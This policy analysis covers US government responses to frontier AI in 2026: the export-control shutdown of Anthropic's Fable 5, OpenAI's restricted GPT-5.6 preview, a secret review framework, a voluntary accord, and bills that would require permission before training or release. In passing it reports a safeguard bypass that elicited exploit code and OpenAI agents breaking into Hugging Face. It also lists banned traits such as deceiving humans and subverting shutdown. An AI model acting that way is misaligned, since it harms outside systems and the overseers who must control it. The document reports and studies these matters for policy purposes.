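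Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass, prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination outside the United States or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story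 carried by News Times.

Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) gives 90 minutes, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as taking effect immediately and mentions no such deadline. Either way, the company had no time to build a new system for checking its users.

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The ban on foreign nationals using the two models therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all users worldwide that evening.

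The government restored access in stages, starting on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could check who was using it.

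To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public shutdown had lasted 19.

It is hard to judge whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

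The government has given less detail. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of others in the department and named CAISI. If CAISI did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is unclear which finding justified the letter.

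Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. BIS had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send such a letter.

The legal basis was also unusual. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to restrict every foreigner's access to an AI model. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill pending in Congress would have extended the agency's powers to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

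The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the government might respond. The government could argue that access might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this a considerable stretch. Users see only the answers, never the weights or the source code. Export rules also already exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program from the ban on release to foreigners in America, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

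Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Members of Congress had already questioned Lutnick about the new use of his powers in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit.

Anthropic had not needed a licence on 9 June, so it had committed no breach. The directive introduced a permission requirement when the model was already on the market, and the requirement applied only to later access. The end of the controls therefore did not authorise anything retroactively.

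### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance.

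OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners got access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

No published order or statute required any of this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limits as a government request and objected to making such a process the long-term default. The company had accepted the limits because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware, however, said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI could also see that Anthropic's most advanced public model had been offline for two weeks by then.

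OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest risk category. The model found bugs and some components of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way of using the model. The restrictions also applied to Terra and Luna, OpenAI's two cheaper and less capable models.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that there had been a green light in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies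 alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The order doesn't stop the government from using other powers, as the Fable 5 directive had shown a month earlier.

### A framework that nobody may copy

The review process that section 3 had called for was due at the start of August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it. The White House showed the document to selected companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the companies could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory.

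Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework reportedly defines neither of those terms clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A group of officials reviews each model, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.

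Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. This makes the test results more relevant to what customers will use. But a developer may have used the model internally for months before the government sees it, and major changes that late would cost more.

The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap, since a developer cannot recall published weights. The reason for the exclusion may be partly practical. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and the Chinese companies behind many leading open models have little reason to care about that. But the exclusion also covers American companies, which do have reason to care.

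People who disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). According to Semafor, companies worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn what to practise from a published hacking test and developers could train their models for it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes keeping the tests secret while publishing the rules. Export controls on encryption long used public limits, such as key length in bits, so companies could work out their obligations even though the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests that the government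 publish the types of capability that trigger a review and set a firm time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

### Whether the autumn models went through the review

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was an obvious candidate for government review because it was the first model the company placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

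Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nor its release-day *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a federal review. *Path to Astra* attributes the delays to OpenAI's own safety work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the security of its systems. It held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions until 28 August. The company made these decisions under its own safety policy, and they affected earlier stages of development than anything the government is known to have asked for.

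GPT-6 Astra's release followed the order of access that the White House prefers. Selected organisations in an OpenAI programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). There was just enough time for a full 30-day review between 4 August, when officials showed companies the framework, and 3 September, but there is no public confirmation that one took place.

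There also appears to be no public record of a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later in the autumn. A review of Anthropic's model seems plausible because the company promised in June to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. If the government reviewed any of these models, the length and results of those reviews remain unknown. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

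### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The one-page accord puts most of the checking in the companies' own hands, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four commitments:

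- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor

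Unlike the June order, the accord covers training and risks beyond cybersecurity. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, but nobody outside the company decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The accord is voluntary, and it leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the commitments into law.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies set the first dates. CNA (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are to be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

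None of these dates depends on the launch of a particular model. If Alder's developer had signed the accord, it could start training on 10 December, before hiring an auditor, and still meet every deadline.

### Voluntary review or licensing in effect

The administration says the whole process is voluntary. The text of the June order supports this, as does the absence of any penalty for declining a review. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast with the order to Anthropic. Astra's release fits this reading too, since OpenAI announced its own safety decision and launched two days later, with no public sign that it had waited for permission.

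Critics describe the government's reviews as a licensing system without published criteria. The newsletter Transformer argued in June that the government had shown it would force a model off the market if it thought the model too dangerous, so in practice companies needed its permission. Transformer accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this version arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also described a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor and expected it to be more burdensome than the previous administration's approach.

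Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. A member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if a company didn't follow the process in the June order, and that the industry now knew this. Kessler, who had the power to issue another directive, was thus linking refusal of the voluntary review to the threat of export controls.

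For a closed model with strong cyber capabilities, the critics' description fits June and July 2026 better than the administration's does. Whether it fits the months since is less certain. The public record contains no second directive and no later request like the one to OpenAI, although a secret process could produce such requests without outsiders knowing. The threat also depends on a legal basis that a court could reject. It has concerned access to finished models, and none of these federal measures required permission to begin a training run.

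The process also lacks the some assurance a licence normally gives that the activity may go ahead. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch, but the Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after release. Alder's developer could give officials the full 30 days, accept their choice of partners and fix every problem they found, and still have no decision to rely on if the Commerce Secretary sent a letter the following week.

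## The case for requiring permission before training

People who want permission before training think that the federal checks of 2026 came too late, because officials can safely refuse a dangerous model only before anyone builds it. By the time officials or outside partners see a model, its weights exist, so a thief could already have copied them, and the developer's staff may have used the model for months.

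The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier model can cause a catastrophe before release, because someone steals it, because staff use it inside the company, or because it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.
2. Once such a model exists, no later check can be relied on to come in time.
3. The developer should not decide alone whether to take this risk, since its competitors push it to go ahead and most of the people at risk have no say.
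4. An authority can judge from a plan, well enough to be useful, which training runs are too dangerous.

Therefore an authority should have to agree before a training run begins.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put a version of this argument before Congress. They support the first premise with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models still being tested. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the break-in.

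The same announcement lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if a model became too capable for their safeguards, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and the sponsors don't think a company should have that choice.

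The case for requiring permission before training depends mostly on the claim that any later check would come too late. If tests on checkpoints reliably revealed danger, an authority could let Alder's developer start training and stop the run midway. If the danger began only with internal use, requiring permission before internal deployment would be enough. Theft is the best support for the claim, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But the risk of theft mainly shows that strong security must be in place before training begins, and a government could require that without ruling on each run.

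Suppose, for illustration, that developers plan 1,000 runs like Alder's, and 20 would end in catastrophe, 8 before release and 12 after. A flawless review before release would prevent the 12. If officials reviewing training plans recognised only a quarter of the dangerous runs, they would prevent 5 catastrophes, including 2 of the 8 before release. Both reviews together would prevent 14. The benefit of requiring permission before training therefore depends on how much harm happens before release and how well officials can identify dangerous runs from their plans. Officials would also refuse some of the 980 harmless runs, and critics such as ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, stress the medical and economic benefits that would be lost.

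### From licences to treaties

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause, but it did not set up any procedure for getting permission.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, was an early proposal for licensing frontier AI. It suggested a licence for wide deployment and possibly another for development, since a model could be stolen before release, and staff and paid testers use it well before the public does, which blurs the line between development and deployment. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its weights from theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper compared this to the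 special certificate that experimental aircraft need before they may fly. It also warned that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and should apply only to the most dangerous activities.

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, has the more ambitious goal of preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It proposes separate licences for running large computing facilities, for training models and for building new applications on them. Before a training run, a developer would register the technical details, predict what the model will be able to do, and explain how it would shut the model down if something went wrong. The regulator could demand changes to the plan before approving it.

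In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be fatal by default, published a draft international agreement that would ban the largest training runs instead of requiring approval for them. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. Alder, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is 120 times the limit, and no safety plan would make it lawful.

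Sanders first tried to limit AI by restricting data centres. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 letter and a later call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The moratorium would have slowed the growth of computing capacity, but a developer with enough chips already installed could have trained Alder immediately. Sanders's next bill targeted training itself.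 *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain also have a bill against superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a permission requirement, each covering different models.

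The permanent ban applies to superintelligence, which the bill defines as either any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or any AI that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or take away its power. The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do.

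The ban also extends to less capable systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, there are six of these, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

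The ban on deployment explicitly covers internal as well as external use. In California, a developer that kept Alder for its own researchers would have to send the state regular summaries of the risk. Under this bill, that internal use would be a crime if Alder showed a listed trait.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that it would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That description includes no fixed end date, so a slow Senate confirmation or a budget dispute could prolong the pause. The threshold is also low for 2026, since that much computing costs about $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler gave.

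### What the developer would file and the department decide

After the pause, a company would need a federal charter (a company licence) to build or sell advanced AI. The charter would give regulators full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

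The bill leaves those rules to the department, so the contents of a plan are still undecided. For Alder, a useful plan would include the compute estimate, the location of the 50,000 chips, and the forecast of the model's abilities and the evidence for it. The developer would also have to explain who can access the weights, how it would contain the model during tests, and which results would make it stop.

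Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the charter as authorisation to develop or distribute these models. So before training, the department would decide whether the company is fit to do the work, with the plan available to it. It would decide on the finished model before release, and Roll Call reports that final approval comes only then. To rule on each training run, the department would have to build that decision into its rules on plans or use its power over the charter. The bill is therefore less purely a requirement for permission before training than the pause suggests.

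After training starts, the department could still order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to subvert shutdown commands.

Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could face up to 20 years in prison for breaking the law, whether deliberately or recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors call the penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company could be dissolved and permanently barred from doing business. It might also have to surrender its technology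 to the government for destruction.

The bill has some support inside the industry. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump could still veto it. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

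### Enforcement through computing hardware

A permission requirement for training is hard to enforce if officials can't tell who is training. Supporters argue that officials can tell, because large runs need a lot of conspicuous equipment. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing hardware is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large clusters and count their chips, sellers can refuse to supply a customer, and very few companies make the most advanced chips.

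Alder's cluster would be hard to hide. If each of the 50,000 chips needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site draws 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. The power company would notice, and so would the firms that sold the chips and built the data centre.

One way to apply the rule is to control chip sales. A government could keep a register of advanced chips, require sellers to report who buys them, and forbid large sales to anyone without a licence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. This limit is low enough that a group hiding a cluster of that size could not do much with it. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach the draft's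 ban at 10^24 operations.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a data centre are doing, since a cluster answering customers' questions looks much like one training a model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would give inspectors a record of its declared training runs, and the inspectors would check the fingerprints against it.

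Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose Alder's developer secretly diverted 5% of its chips to another model. Those 2,500 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days. If inspectors examined 100 chips at random and could recognise every diverted one, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The hard part is building chips whose records the owner can't falsify, and making sure that inspectors know about every chip.

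Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could check customers' identities and refuse large jobs that lack a licence number. A developer would find it hard to avoid this check by dividing the work. If Alder's developer split the run equally among five providers, each would still handle 2.4 × 10^25 operations, well above the bill's threshold of 10^25. Keeping every share below the threshold would take 13 providers, and training across so many sites is slow and awkward. Providers could also detect the split by comparing their records.

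These measures work poorly against a country that refuses to take part. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not these were in place. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Supporters of a treaty reply that rival governments could use the same hardware checks to verify each other's promises. This is plausible for large, declared data centres but much less certain for chips a government has hidden in advance.

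### Judging a model that does not exist

Critics of requiring permission before training argue that officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. There are no weights to test before the training run, and Alder's developer can forecast the model's loss much more accurately than its abilities. An official who reads the training plan may therefore have little idea whether the model will help a novice make a pathogen.

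Supporters answer that the authority would first approve the plan and its safeguards, then judge the model once it exists. American drug regulation has a similar step. A company must file its plan before first testing a new drug in people, and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The agency doesn't yet know whether the drug works, but it decides whether the trial is safe enough to begin by examining the trial design, the manufacturing and the results in animals.

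The comparison supports reviewing security before training more strongly than it supports reviewing capabilities. Officials can inspect locks, networks and access lists as well before training as after it, so they would have good grounds to refuse permission to train Alder if hundreds of employees could copy its weights. Evidence about capabilities is weaker because animal tests use the actual drug, whereas a developer can offer only results from smaller or earlier models, which may lack the ability that makes Alder dangerous.

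Checks during training would fill part of this gap. The authority could first approve Alder's run up to 10^25 operations, reached on the third day, then require tests before letting it continue to 4 × 10^25, reached on about the twelfth day of computing. A third approval would cover the rest. At the second and third approvals, officials would have weights to test, and the developer would have spent only part of its budget if they refused.

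Alder's computing costs about $2.4 million a day, so leaving the cluster idle for two three-day reviews would cost about $14 million. The developer could continue training during the tests and risk wasting that work if the results are bad, but the model would then keep improving while officials decide. Early checks could also miss abilities that appear only later in training.

Some supporters argue that if nobody can tell in advance whether a model will be safe, nobody should be allowed to train it. This is consistent, and it explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a ban instead of a licence. But these supporters give up the premise that an authority can usefully distinguish between training plans. They also need to believe that the danger is high enough to justify stopping many harmless models, and the difficulty of forecasting doesn't establish that by itself.

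### Thresholds that age

A threshold based on training compute becomes less accurate as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24.

A developer could then build an equally capable model at an eighth of the threshold without telling anyone. Cheaper chips would also bring more ordinary models above the threshold, and the department would have to process their applications.

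One reply is to let the department move the threshold as the technology changes. Lowering it catches efficient models but also covers universities and small companies, while raising it exempts them but misses efficient models. A rule based on what a model can do avoids this trade-off, and the precursor list is an attempt at such a rule. But a developer may not know whether the rule applies until it has trained the model. A combined rule could use compute to decide who must file a plan and capabilities to decide who must stop.

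The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft deals with the problem more directly by also restricting research that would make training more efficient. The threshold would then become outdated more slowly, but enforcement would require supervising what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. A pre-training rule based on compute alone will probably need either such restrictions or an ever lower threshold if it is to last for many years.

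### The precursor list and models already in use

The most damaging objection to the wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is that, if its sponsors are right about today's models, it would outlaw systems that companies already use. The sponsors warned in their press release that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. In November, Reason pointed out that the bill's list of banned traits includes both abilities.

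The bill's wording gives companies limited ways to avoid this. A company could argue that its model doesn't "greatly" accelerate AI research, although METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research and development. But the bill covers a model that automates research, however much it accelerates the work. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, only once and never defines it.

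Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". One way to keep that promise would be to remove a model's dangerous traits and leave the rest in use, and the sponsors want the department to supervise that work. This seems feasible for some traits, since a developer can filter requests about weapons. It is harder for AI research, because the skills that let a model write ordinary software also let it write the code for training another model. How the bill would treat existing models during the transition is a separate question, but the same list of traits would apply to new ones.

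The list could also leave the department with little to approve. A frontier model trained in 2027 will almost certainly be able to speed up AI research, so it would be banned however good its developer's plan and security were. Supporters who want a working permit system would need to make some of the listed traits trigger stricter safeguards instead of a ban. Others would welcome the bans because they want frontier training to stop.

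Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. The bill would be easier to explain, but it would target the trait that is hardest to separate from normal work, since programmers at every large developer already use AI to write code. To be enforceable, it would have to specify how much of the research a model may do, and with how little human direction, before the developer must stop.

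## The case for requiring permission only before release

If permission is required only before release, officials don't have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Alder's developer could train the model without asking anyone, but would need an authority's permission before giving outsiders access. Supporters think this would address most of the danger with much less burden than requiring a permit for every training run.

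Supporters of requiring permission only before release argue first that once Alder is finished, testers can measure its abilities instead of forecasting them. They can run the 100 pathogen trials, try to break the safeguards, and repeat the tests after the developer has fixed a problem. An official who refuses release can cite a test result, and the developer knows what it has to change.

Release also exposes far more people to the model. Suppose one person in a million would try to use Alder to build a weapon. The expected number of such people is 0.005 among 5,000 employees and 100 among 100 million users. This comparison covers only deliberate misuse. The risks of theft and of unwanted behaviour by the model itself depend much less on the number of users.

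Requiring permission only before release also lets developers try new training methods, including ones meant to make models safer, without a permit. If developers carried out 1,000 large training runs in a year and released 150 of the resulting models, the authority would examine only those 150.

The clearest current version of this view is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which his office announced on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee them.

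### The drug-approval model

Supporters often compare such a rule with the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug but, as *Certified Safe* recounts, gave the FDA only 60 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling, so the law in effect created a standstill period. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

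Today the company produces the evidence by testing the drug in animals and then usually in three rounds of human trials, which grow from a few dozen volunteers to as many as several thousand patients. The FDA sets the standard of proof and often discusses the trial design in advance, so the company knows which results would count as success. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it for a stated use. After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can demand new warnings or further studies, or withdraw its approval.

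For Alder, this would mean having to pass the pathogen trials, with the limit published in advance. The federal reviews of 2026 had no such limit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of vetting regimes in general, complained that nobody knew what would make Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 safe enough to release.

Control over market entry also gives companies a strong reason to comply. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms often budget for fines each year. If Alder would earn $5 million a day, a 90-day refusal would cost its developer $450 million, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The institute also cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to find out in order to sell them. An approval rule might produce similar research on AI models,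 whose workings even their developers understand poorly.

The comparison with medicines has limits. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They warn that a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- The product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed composition, whereas a developer may change Alder every few weeks.
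- The possible harms are deeply uncertain. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can list everything that Alder might help someone do.
- The risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas one user of Alder could harm thousands who never used it.
- Several parties share the work. One company might train the model, another add tools and a third sell the result.

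Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic because few companies can afford to build frontier models, so a regulator would have few to examine, and because approval would make developers share what they know about their models.

The AI Now Institute (2024) separately concluded that FDA-style review suits a particular application better than the general model it is built on. Testers can check whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice, but it may be impossible to identify every harm from a general model in advance. This is a good reason not to ask an authority to certify Alder as safe for all purposes. A rule could instead cover only a few named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it would miss any danger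 lawmakers had not listed.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic took this narrower approach in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and from automated research that could make the other three worse.

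Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be "a way to block or deter deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's policy ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

A power to block a model is weaker than a requirement to get permission. Under the framework, Alder's developer could publish its test results and release the model on the same day. An agency would review the published documents and could act if it found one of these violations:

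- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found that the model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use.

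Anthropic also offered lawmakers several ways to limit the agency's power. One would prevent officials from acting on their own assessment of the risk. If government scientists thought Alder dangerous but the developer and a competent, independent evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act. Another would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Such limits would make it much harder to issue an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. They would also leave much of the judgement to an evaluator hired by the developer.

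A confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would make it even harder to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

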